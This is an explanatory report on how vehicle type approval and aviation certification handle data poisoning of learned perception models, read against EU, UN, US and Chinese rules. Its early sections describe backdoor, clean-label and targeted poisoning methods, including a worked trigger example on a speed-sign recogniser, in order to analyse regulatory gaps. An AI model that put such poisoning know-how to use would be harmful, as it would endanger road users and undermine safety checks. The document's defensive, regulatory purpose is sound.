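# Type approval and certification of learned perception systems in transport against data poisoning

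## What type approval certifies and what data poisoning changes

In type approval, a public authority certifies that the design of a vehicle or vehicle part meets the rules. The authority examines documents and a few samples, and its certificate then covers every unit the maker builds to the same design. Aircraft, trains and ships have their own certification procedures, based on a similar idea.

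All of these vehicles increasingly rely on learned perception models, which are programs, usually neural networks, that turn camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into objects, lanes, signs or signals. A training algorithm derives the model's rules from examples instead of engineers writing them, so somebody who tampers with the examples can change the finished model without touching its code. This is called data poisoning. The most difficult form for an approval authority is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in front of the sensor. The evidence an authority could rely on to rule out such tampering depends first on what an approval certifies.

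### How type approval works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) governs type approval for cars, vans, lorries, buses and their trailers. The manufacturer applies to one approval authority in one member state and declares that no authority has already refused or withdrawn approval for the same type. A manufacturer that fails in one country therefore cannot try again in another. A European approval is valid in every member state, according to RDW's *Type Approval process*, a guide from the Dutch approval authority.

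The manufacturer submits an information folder of data, drawings and photographs with the application, plus whatever else the authority requests. Under the European Union regulation, the authority and the technical service (the laboratory or assessor it designates to do the testing) may also see any software and algorithms they consider necessary. Both may ask for documents on how the manufacturer developed the system. The article that grants this access does not mention training data. A request for development documents could plausibly cover it, but only if an assessor thought to ask.

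The technical service then tests vehicles or parts, which must be representative of the type. Where the rules give a range for a test parameter, the service may pick any value within it, which makes it harder to tune a vehicle to a single value. Simulation can replace some physical tests if the authority agrees. Before issuing the certificate, the authority verifies that the manufacturer has arrangements for building every unit to match the approved type. The authority must refuse a type that presents a serious risk to safety, even if it meets every applicable requirement.

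From then on the manufacturer issues each car a certificate of conformity, which declares that the car matches the approved type. The authority checks by taking samples at the manufacturer's premises, at least once every three years unless a more specific rule sets another interval. Separate market surveillance authorities also test vehicles. The European Union requires each country to run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new registrations, and never fewer than five. A country that registers two million vehicles a year must run at least fifty tests, at least ten of them on emissions.

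The manufacturer must tell the authority without delay of any change to what the approval file records. If no test needs repeating, the authority issues revised pages, which the regulation calls a revision. If the change calls for further tests or alters the certificate, the authority issues an extension with a new number. A change too large for an extension needs a new approval. The authority can withdraw an approval when production no longer matches the type, and an approval becomes invalid if it turns out to be based on false declarations, falsified results or withheld data.

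The scope of an approval depends on what counts as the same type. For a passenger car, the criteria are the maker's name and the essential parts of the body structure. Features such as the engine, axles and mass distinguish variants and versions within a type. Software is not among the criteria, though rules for individual systems partly fill that gap.

### Self-certification in the United States

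In the United States, manufacturers certify their own products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues safety standards but does not approve or certify vehicles. Manufacturers must also keep their products free of safety-related defects. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* states that a manufacturer of faulty equipment must notify owners and provide a remedy, usually at no charge. Manufacturers need a reasonable basis for certifying, which can come from engineering analysis, physical tests or computer simulation, according to SEMA, a trade association for the aftermarket parts business.

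NHTSA has run a compliance testing programme since 1968, but the test procedures in the standards apply to the agency's own testing. NHTSA (2020) restated that a manufacturer need not even ensure that its vehicle can undergo them. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) adopts the strict definition of certification as written assurance from a third party, which the American arrangement hardly meets.

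For poisoning, the European and American systems differ mostly in when an authority can examine a perception model. A European authority can do so before the first sale, though it may not use the opportunity. Under the American safety standards, no agency has that opportunity, so a planted fault that the maker's own checks miss will be found, if at all, as a defect in cars already on the road.

### Training a traffic-sign recogniser

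Traffic signs are a convenient running example because European law now requires cars to determine the speed limit. Intelligent speed assistance, which warns a driver who exceeds the limit or holds the car's speed down, became compulsory for new vehicle types on 6 July 2022 and for all new vehicles on 7 July 2024, under the timetable in Council of the EU (2021). A system may get the limit from road signs, infrastructure signals or map data. Suppose a supplier chooses a camera and a neural network to read the signs.

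The supplier collects 200,000 photographs of road signs, say, and pays people to label each one "limit 50", "limit 80", "stop" and so on. It keeps back 20,000 photographs for validation and another 20,000 for testing, and trains on the remaining 160,000. The network's parameters, or weights, are a very large set of numbers that start out more or less random. The training algorithm runs photographs through the network in batches, measures with a loss function how far the outputs lie from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Write x for a photograph, y for its label, f_θ for the network with weights θ, and L for the loss. Training then looks for the θ that makes

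(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

as small as possible over the n training photographs. The engineers use the validation set to choose settings and to decide when to stop. The test set gives a final estimate of accuracy on photographs that played no part in training.

Nobody writes down what a "50" looks like for a learned model. According to Tambon and colleagues, engineers write the rules of conventional software as code, and a specification of the code is enough. A learned model's specification must also cover the data and the learning process. Their review of 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 found no method for third-party certification of such software. It excluded security threats on the grounds that security is an issue for every system.

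To be approved, the finished recogniser must meet the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). It must recognise numerical speed-limit signs and determine the limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign. This requirement covers at least signs that conform to national standards and have no significant damage, such as fading or vandalism. Assessors use a catalogue of the signs in use in each member state. The supplier can have the system approved as a separate unit, so the same recogniser may be used in several car models.

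The Commission defines a "type" of speed-assistance system by specific hardware and overall software architecture that do not differ in essential respects, such as functionality and performance on the road. The definition does not mention weights. On a natural reading, two networks with the same architecture but different weights belong to one type if they perform alike, and the evidence for that comes largely from tests.

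### Kinds of poisoning

A poisoner replaces some of the pairs of photograph and label in the sum above, which changes the weights that minimise it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies these attacks largely by the attacker's goal.

The crudest aim is to make the recogniser bad at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. An attacker can do this by swapping labels, such as those on photographs of "50" and "80" signs, though this may require mislabelling a large share of the data. The damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so a supplier with a clean test set would probably notice it long before applying for approval.

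Targeted poisoning changes the output for a small number of chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might want the system to read the "30" sign outside one school as "80" but read every other sign correctly. A related attack targets a whole subpopulation of inputs, such as all signs in snow. Overall accuracy changes little if the targeted cases are rare in the test set.

A backdoor ties the false output to a trigger. NIST traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. In the running example, the attacker puts a small yellow square on 800 of the 160,000 training photographs (0.5%) and labels all of them "limit 80". Because no other photograph contains the square, the network can learn the 800 false examples with almost no loss of accuracy on the remaining 159,200. Its clean accuracy,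 meaning accuracy on inputs without the trigger, barely changes, but anyone can now make it read a "30" sign as "80" by adding a yellow sticker. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the network gives the attacker's chosen output.

If the supplier splits its photographs into training and test sets after the tampering, some of the stickered images end up in the test set with their false labels, and the poisoned network's false outputs count as correct. Triggers can also take forms other than stickers. Researchers have used natural-looking reflections and, in face recognition, sunglasses and earrings. Some triggers change position or vary with the image.

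Anyone who looked through the 800 photographs would see "30" signs labelled "80" and suspect tampering. Clean-label poisoning removes that clue, because every tampered photograph keeps a label that looks right. The attacker could put the yellow square only on photographs that really do show "80" signs, and blur or distort the numerals just enough that the network comes to depend on the square. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples but are more realistic, because the attacker does not need to control the labels. Clean-label methods can also be used for targeted poisoning.

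Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters inputs at the time of use to fool a network trained without tampering. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Hamon and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency and Joint Research Centre, showed a sticker-like disturbance that made a recogniser classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". A backdoor attack can look the same on the road, since somebody must also present the trigger. But an evasion attacker has to find a pattern that works on an existing model, and a tester can search for such patterns by the same methods. The author of a backdoor chooses the pattern before the model exists, so a tester who has only the model's outputs must guess what it is.

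### Where an attacker could reach the data

Many people handle the supplier's photographs. Some of the photographs may come from public datasets, and NIST reports that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public data that developers use to train models. Unlike clean-label attackers, who do not control the labels, labelling contractors can enter a wrong label or add a trigger to an image before they return it.

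Suppliers can also start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained, and adapt it with their own photographs. Dede and colleagues list third-party pretrained models as part of today's automotive supply chain. If the backdoor was already in the pretrained model, an audit of the supplier's own 200,000 photographs would not detect it. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor, since researchers have designed backdoors to survive further training of the last few layers on clean data.

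A manufacturer may also have its fleet send back pictures of signs that were hard for the recogniser to classify, for use in the next round of training. Anyone who can place an object beside a road can then contribute training data without breaking into any computer system. In the real poisoning incidents that NIST describes, which involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, the attackers similarly relied on a system that kept updating itself from the data it received.

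Insiders are the hardest attackers to keep out. An employee or contractor with access to the training code may not need to alter any training images, since one published attack manipulates only the randomness used in training. NIST classes this as model poisoning, but the approval authority would face much the same problem as with data poisoning.

It is unclear how likely such attacks are. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, and none of the incidents it documents involves a vehicle. In 2021, Dede and colleagues knew of attacks on AI in automated cars only from theoretical analyses and controlled experiments. The concern is based on experiments and the many ways an attacker could poison a system. There is no record of crashes to support it, though a backdoor that has not been triggered would leave no record.

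### What an approval takes for granted

Assessing a few samples once makes sense if the samples represent the type, they behave in use as they do under test, and the design stays fixed. These assumptions are reasonable for a brake or a headlamp.

Poisoning before approval does not stop production cars from matching the approved type, because copies of a set of weights are identical, unlike physical parts such as brake discs. If the test car has the backdoor, so does every other car with that software, and checks on production samples will confirm that they conform. The European Commission also wants roadworthiness inspectors to be able to verify the integrity of speed-assistance software electronically, where the vehicle allows it. This helps against modifications made after a car leaves the factory, but does little against earlier poisoning, because the manufacturer itself released the poisoned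 weights.

A backdoor or a targeted attack breaks the inference from test results to performance in use. A car that brakes well at 80 and at 100 km/h will very likely brake well at 90, and testers routinely rely on that kind of continuity. But they can infer almost nothing about how a recogniser will read a sign with a yellow square on it from its correct outputs on ten thousand ordinary signs. The speed-assistance rules may widen this gap, since a sign with a sticker could count as vandalised and so fall outside the conditions in which the system has to perform. Availability poisoning is the exception, because it makes the recogniser perform badly on ordinary signs too, including those used in tests.

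*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), warns that manufacturers can overfit to predefined test scenarios and recommends that authorities update and randomise them. This helps against a manufacturer who tunes a car to the test, but it helps against a backdoor only if the randomly chosen scenarios happen to include the trigger.

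The European Union regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that their vehicles are not designed to alter their performance in test procedures in such a way that they fail to comply in normal operation. A backdoor has roughly this effect, but the manufacturer did not design it and does not know about it. The duty to "ensure" arguably covers this case, although a yellow square on a speed sign is arguably not a condition to expect in normal operation. The provision on withheld data fits no better, since a manufacturer who is a victim of poisoning has withheld nothing. An authority that learns of a suspected serious risk must review the approval and correct or withdraw it where appropriate, but this depends on someone discovering the problem.

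Retraining breaks the assumption that the design stays fixed, even without an attacker. Training on new photographs changes the weights, so the recogniser becomes a different function on the same hardware and under the same name. The European Commission's definition of a type refers to performance in "up-to-date condition", so it seems to expect some change. Whether the authority is told of a particular change depends on what the approval file records and on the separate UN rules for software updates. If it isn't told, the certificate rests on tests of a model that the updated cars no longer run. The link between sample and type then also weakens, because some cars have the update and others do not.

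Each round of retraining brings in new data, so an attacker who was too late to poison the approved model can target the next one. Dede and colleagues therefore recommend that security assessments of data and models continue throughout a system's life. ITF also wants regulation to cover the whole life cycle, and wants developers to handle training data in a way that lets others identify contamination from attacks.

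## What the rules for road vehicles require

To get the sign recogniser approved as part of an ordinary car, the manufacturer must show how it keeps attackers out, as cybersecurity rules require. If the car drives itself, rules on automated driving also require the manufacturer to show how it knows that the car is safe. Either set of rules could oblige the manufacturer to account for its 200,000 photographs, depending largely on how an assessor interprets a few general phrases.

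The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), drafts most of these rules under two treaties. Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulations under the 1998 Agreement also suit countries without type approval, such as the United States.

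### The cybersecurity management system

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) governs the cybersecurity of cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. In the European Union it has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency.

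Approval takes two steps. The authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which is the organisation and processes it uses to handle the risk of attack. A manufacturer that passes receives a certificate valid for at most three years and can then apply for approval of a vehicle type.

The management system must cover the whole life of a vehicle type, from development onward. This is probably the regulation's most useful feature for training data, because the manufacturer or its supplier trains the first version of a model before anyone applies for approval. The manufacturer must show that it has processes for identifying and treating risks, testing, keeping its risk assessment current and detecting attacks on vehicles in use. It must also show how it manages its dependence on contracted suppliers and service providers. These include a company hired to label photographs,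 but not a stranger who uploads pictures to a public dataset, because the stranger has no contract. The manufacturer can address the risk from those uploads only by asking its supplier where the pictures came from.

For the vehicle type itself, UNECE requires the manufacturer to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and take proportionate measures against every risk identified. The authority or its technical service checks documents to confirm that the manufacturer has collected and verified the necessary information through its supply chain. It then tests a vehicle to see whether the documented measures are in place, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated high. The authority must refuse approval if it has not received enough information. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on attacks and on whether its measures still work.

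The Vehicle Certification Agency describes this as an audit-based approach in which its staff assess the management system and interview the people involved, and says it is very different from the approach of conventional regulations. An auditor could therefore ask who labelled the sign photographs and how the supplier would notice a changed label. The vehicle test adds little, because a tester can try to break into a car's diagnostic port but can't tell from the car who had access to the labelling platform two years earlier.

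Manufacturers and suppliers must make enough information available for the checks, even if it includes trade secrets, and the authority must keep it confidential. Some material can stay with the manufacturer, provided assessors can inspect it at the time of approval and the manufacturer keeps it for ten years after production ends. This arrangement would suit training records, since an authority could examine them without taking a copy of the dataset. But the regulation does not explicitly include them, and the information document that accompanies an application has entries for the risk assessment, the countermeasures, the tests and the supply chain, but none for data.

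### Whether the threat list reaches the training pipeline

An annex to Regulation 155 lists more than sixty examples of threats and weaknesses that every manufacturer must consider. The list doesn't mention training data or machine learning, and it uses "backdoors" to mean hidden ways into a server. Whether it covers poisoning therefore depends on how broadly its general entries are interpreted, though a few of them come close to describing it.

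One entry concerns staff who abuse their privileges on back-end servers. It would cover an employee who tampers with pictures of road signs that the fleet has sent back for the next round of training. However, its heading limits it to servers "related to vehicles in the field". A training cluster that has never exchanged data with a car on the road might fall outside the entry, and a contractor's labelling platform very probably does.

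Another entry describes software manipulated before an update, even though the update process itself is intact. Poisoned retraining closely resembles this. UNECE prescribes a secure update procedure as the countermeasure, but like the integrity checks at roadworthiness inspections, it does little once the manufacturer itself releases poisoned weights.

The entry closest to data poisoning concerns compromised parts and supplies, and covers hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". A recogniser that reads every sign with a yellow square as "80" fits that description almost literally. The prescribed countermeasure is to follow best practice for secure hardware and software development. For conventional software, that would typically include reviewing code and checking where components come from. A supplier could do this conscientiously without ever checking its training labels,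 unless it had decided that best practice also covers data.

The list is not meant to be complete, and manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a page on a website that indexes UN vehicle-regulation papers, records the conclusions of a workshop for the treaty countries. The workshop found that the regulation had its main impact by requiring manufacturers to analyse threats and assess risks, and that the annex should not become the primary focus or a checklist. On that reading, a manufacturer with a learned perception model should assess poisoning whether or not the annex mentions it. Dede and colleagues discussed the threat to cars in 2021, so it would be hard to call it unforeseeable.

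The regulation seems to cover someone who puts altered signs beside a road, knowing that passing cars will photograph them for training, because it defines a threat broadly enough to include any potential cause of an incident that may harm a system or a person. A manufacturer could object that this person touches no component, and that the regulation defines cybersecurity as the protection of vehicles from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The wording of the annex therefore matters, because the regulation expressly requires authorities to refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every listed threat. To refuse approval because of an unlisted threat, an authority would first have to argue that it was relevant.

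WP.29 can add entries to the list. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed some for attacks that reach automated vehicles through the companies operating them. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK reasoned that the regulation covers risks from suppliers, whereas operators are customers. The proposal deals with false messages, injected code and unauthorised access, but someone could propose an entry on training data in the same way.

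Another British proposal from the same month would let makers of electronic parts obtain their own cybersecurity approval. At present only vehicle manufacturers can do so, which means the approval authority does not deal directly with the company that trained the recogniser. Under the proposal, it could deal directly with that supplier, which holds the training photographs.

Change could also come from a single approval authority. Before granting its first approval under Regulation 155, and whenever it changes its approach, an authority must upload its assessment methods and minimum performance levels to a database that the others can read. If the authorities cannot settle a disagreement themselves, the responsible working party agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. So if the Dutch authority, for example, began asking for evidence about training data, the others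 would find out and might have to take a position.

### Fully automated vehicles in the European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adds rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. The rules apply to the automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all the driving. The regulation covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves in suitable car parks.

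The Commission considered these systems too complex to approve by tests alone, so manufacturers must also supply documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios throughout its life. They need a safety management system too, which is an audited set of processes for keeping the product safe.

The definitions are wide enough to include a backdoor. "Malfunctioning behaviour" covers any unintended behaviour of a component with respect to its design intent, which includes a backdoor that makes the recogniser read a "30" as "80". A manufacturer that declares its vehicle free of unreasonable risk is therefore implicitly making a claim about backdoors too. Evidence for that claim is hard to find, and neither the articles nor the definitions mention training data.

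One entry in the information document might cover training data. The manufacturer must describe the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined" (ADS is the automated driving system). For a learned model, a full answer would have to describe the training data as well as the training procedure. An assessor who took this view could ask where the training photographs came from and who could change them. However, the phrase is vague enough that a manufacturer could answer by describing its software tools, and an authority might accept that.

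The rules also distinguish ordinary traffic scenarios from critical ones, which include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". The Commission's examples are heavy rain, glare, human factors and lost connections. A speed sign with a yellow square on it could also count, but someone would have to think of the square to include it in a scenario.

The Commission changed these rules with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which it adopted on 3 March 2026. The consolidated text dates from 24 March. The reform matters mainly because it changes how many vehicles manufacturers can register. Under the small-series scheme, the limit had been 1,500 vehicles of a type each year in the European Union. According to Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU legislation, the Commission now considers it appropriate to lift that limit, starting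 with automated parking, because the technology is ready for large-scale production and the UN rules on steering and braking have caught up. A planted fault in a parking system could then reach far more cars under one approval. Low speeds and predefined car parks would limit the harm, but a car that fails to recognise a child behind it could still kill the child.

### The Artificial Intelligence Act and its exemption for vehicles

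European Union law mentions data poisoning by name in the Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the manipulation of training data and tampering with pretrained components. Article 10 requires them to manage their data properly, which includes knowing how they collected it and where it came from. Together these provisions come close to covering what an authority would want to ask about the 200,000 photographs.

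The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to cars. The Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes transparency duties on some others and reserves its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that existing EU law subjects to third-party assessment. An annex divides those product laws into two lists. AI in products on the first list, such as machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices, must meet the Act's own requirements. The second list covers road vehicles, aircraft, railways and marine equipment, and Article 2(2) exempts AI in these products from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 10 and 15.

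The Act still requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new detailed rules under the vehicle laws. One of the laws the Act amends in this way is *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, known as the General Safety Regulation. According to the Czech guide *EU regulations for the automotive industry*, by NLFnorm, this amendment applies from 2 August 2026.

The Commission's rules on automated driving systems rest on Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation, the article that the AI Act amends. The Commission revised those rules in March 2026, five months before the date that NLFnorm gives, so on that timetable it will first have to consider the requirement on poisoning at the next revision. The instruction may not apply to the speed-assistance rules, because the Commission adopted them under a different article.

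It is uncertain how much the instruction will achieve. The Commission has to take the requirement into account but need not copy it, and could decide that Regulation 155 already does enough. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since vehicle makers already deal with an approval authority and a second set of assessors could make contradictory demands. But the exemption leaves suppliers of pedestrian detection without the explicit duty regarding poisoned data that suppliers of medical imaging software have.

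This is the Act as the European Union adopted it in 2024. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including later dates for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on a particular article should check the current consolidated text.

### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

In June 2026 WP.29 adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 Agreement, provides for type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26, under the 1998 Agreement, is meant to work also in countries that do not use type approval.

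Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by late January 2027. It will enter into force on the day of its adoption, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a report on the June vote, gave an expected delay of roughly one month, which does not match the official notice.

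The vote in June established Global Technical Regulation 26, but the regulation does not bind manufacturers. According to the US regulator NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of such a regulation into its own law, or explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. Possible chapters include safety management systems and safety cases, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.

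Both texts require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They contain few fixed tests of whether a vehicle meets that standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

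The safety management system must cover the full life cycle of the driving system, and auditors examine it. Under draft guidance on applying the rules, they check, among other things, the safety policy's principles and objectives, organisational structure, evidence of commitment and means of involving staff in a culture of safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A company could satisfy all of these checks and still buy its labelled photographs from a contractor with careless access controls. To discover this, auditors would have to examine individual data suppliers.

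A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. In the running example, the manufacturer might claim that the vehicle obeys speed limits throughout the area where it operates. It would support this with a narrower claim, that the recogniser reads at least, say, 99.9% of signs correctly, and support that claim with results from the 20,000 test photographs and from driving trials. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that nobody tampered with the photographs. A critical reviewer could insist that the manufacturer state this premise as a claim and supply evidence for it, such as access records or an independent check of the labels. If neither the manufacturer nor the reviewer thinks of it, the safety case can look complete without it.

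*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with prescribing a single performance figure. The lack of a fixed figure probably helps against poisoning, because a manufacturer could meet a fixed accuracy requirement with a backdoored recogniser and then have little reason to look further.

Manufacturers must gather test evidence in three settings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Virtual tests run all or part of the driving system in simulated traffic, where testers can try many variations cheaply and safely. Track tests put a real vehicle into arranged situations on a closed site. Public road tests put it in ordinary traffic. Because simulations can be inaccurate, the manufacturer must show that its virtual tools are credible. Authorities can also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. In all three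 settings, testers can find a backdoor only if their tests happen to include its trigger.

After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor how its vehicles perform and report to the authority, and each vehicle must carry a device that stores safety-relevant data. The manufacturer can report only what it measures. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on possible indicators to the UN working group, using a US dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The results are given as areas under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These are good scores for such indicators, but neither indicator would register anything unusual if a car with a poisoned perception system drove at 80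 past a school on an empty road, because there would be no vehicle close ahead.

NHTSA summarises the draft under six headings, none of which is training data. Evidence about the training photographs would therefore have to come mainly through the safety management system and the safety case. During drafting, in December 2025, the associations of car parts suppliers and carmakers submitted a paper, CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), to clarify a statement on the use of artificial intelligence.

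Work on a second phase has begun, and some of it is relevant to poisoning. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision telling the authority how to check that manufacturers meet them. In October Japan proposed a review of the rules for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its paper lists concerns including poor visibility into the model's decisions and difficulty in finding the causes of accidents. An end-to-end system also has no separate sign recogniser whose output a tester could compare with the sign, so a planted fault could turn a camera image directly into a wrong acceleration command.

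Britain has also raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that one audit would serve several manufacturers. Its paper warns that companies might then withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Training data would be an obvious thing to withhold, because it is expensive to collect and competitors would want it.

### China's mandatory standard

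On 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notification, China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for vehicles that can drive themselves in some or all of their operating conditions. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from an office that follows Chinese standards for European industry, describes it as a legally binding minimum for market access. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automatic parking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, new types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028.

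China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule was based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. IGARR's *China* (2026), a March notice that predates the final text, mentions an assessment of the safety case as well as conformity tests. TechNode lists the final standard's subjects as driving tasks, interaction with people, notices to users, safety assurance and remote assistance. If the standard covers training data, it most likely does so under safety assurance. An assessor in China, much like one in Europe, would then have to decide how much proof to demand about data that the manufacturer may have bought from someone else.

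### The WP.29 group on artificial intelligence

Approval authorities have wide powers to question manufacturers, but they also need to know what to ask. In March 2025 the United Kingdom, speaking also for Germany, proposed a WP.29 working group on artificial intelligence. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) summarises the proposal's reasoning: manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities and technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing how developers had built them. The admission is notable because both countries' own authorities grant such approvals. WP.29 agreed to set up the group. A year later the Swedish representative still saw a need to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI.

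The group has been compiling a catalogue of risks. The April 2026 version lists 23, including data poisoning, across five stages from specification to use on the road (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). For each risk, the catalogue lists standards and frameworks that address it, including the AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on AI safety in road vehicles. The Act's provisions on poisoning therefore serve as advice for vehicles, even though vehicles are largely exempt from them.

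Members disagreed about how long the list should be. CLEPA and OICA submitted a version with 14 risks. Britain wanted to add six organisational ones, including poor management of the AI supply chain and a lack of independence between development and verification. Independence is particularly relevant to poisoning because an insider who controls both the training and test photographs can plant a fault and make sure the tests do not expose it.

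A later draft, sent to WP.29 in June 2026, lists insufficient documentation and traceability among the risks to the system as a whole, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*. Without a record of where each photograph came from, neither the supplier nor an authority can trace a suspicious label to the person who entered it. WP.29 has extended the group's mandate by a year, and the formal document is due at its June 2027 session. In July 2026 the group's chairs offered to help rework the draft because of what they called structural shortcomings (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system that would also cover data.

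The finished document will describe risks and illustrate ways of managing them, so it will not oblige anyone to test for poisoning or keep records. It could still affect risk assessments under Regulation 155. Once a UN document written partly for approval authorities lists data poisoning as a known risk of AI in vehicles, a manufacturer will find it harder to justify leaving poisoning out of the "exhaustive" assessment the regulation requires.

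The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Legal force | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Not named; duties on suppliers and on "any other relevant risk" can cover it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for fully automated vehicles in the EU | Not named in the articles or definitions; applicants must explain how the driving logic is determined |
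| EU AI Act | In force, but vehicles are exempt from most of it | Article 15 names data poisoning; for vehicles, the Commission must only take it into account in certain new rules |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not in force; objection period ends in late January 2027 | Evidence would come mainly through the safety management system and safety case |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Established, but needs adoption into national law | As for Regulation 185 |
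| GB 44721-2026 | Mandatory in China for new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 | Not among the subjects TechNode lists; safety assurance may cover it |
| WP.29 document on AI | Draft guidance, due in June 2027 | Names data poisoning as a risk |

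## What the rules for aircraft, trains and ships require

Aviation has gone further than road transport in dealing with poisoned training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, has published guidance that names data poisoning and sets out what developers should record about their data. Most of this guidance is not yet binding. Rail and shipping have no comparable guidance.

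### Why conventional software assurance does not fit

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, aviation's counterpart to type approval. Authorities expect any function whose failure could destroy a large aircraft to fail less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could demonstrate so low a rate, so authorities also examine how developers built the software.

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, or ED-12C in Europe. Developers break each requirement into smaller ones until programmers can write code from them. Each piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and each requirement needs tests. For all but the least critical software, developers then measure which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something no requirement calls for.

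This gives reasonable protection against planted code. Suppose a programmer adds an instruction that shifts the landing path 20 metres to the left at one airport. The instruction creates a branch that traces to no requirement and that ordinary tests never run. A neural network can learn the same behaviour without any extra branch. Its code is a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic, and processing a single image runs nearly all of it. The planted behaviour is in the values of the weights, and nobody can trace a weight to a requirement.

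*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, by a committee of the standards body SAE International, examines this mismatch and lists reasons why developers cannot rely on the existing standards for AI. EASA (2026) made much the same point as Tambon and colleagues when it told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process.

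### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls its alternative "learning assurance". Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements leading down the left side to the code and tests leading back up the right. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera systems for aircraft, describes a W-shaped version that adds steps for managing data, training the model and verifying the result.

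The most detailed final version of EASA's concept paper on machine learning is Issue 02, published in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Although it is only guidance, EASA can apply it to individual certification projects, so an applicant may have to address it before any general rule exists.

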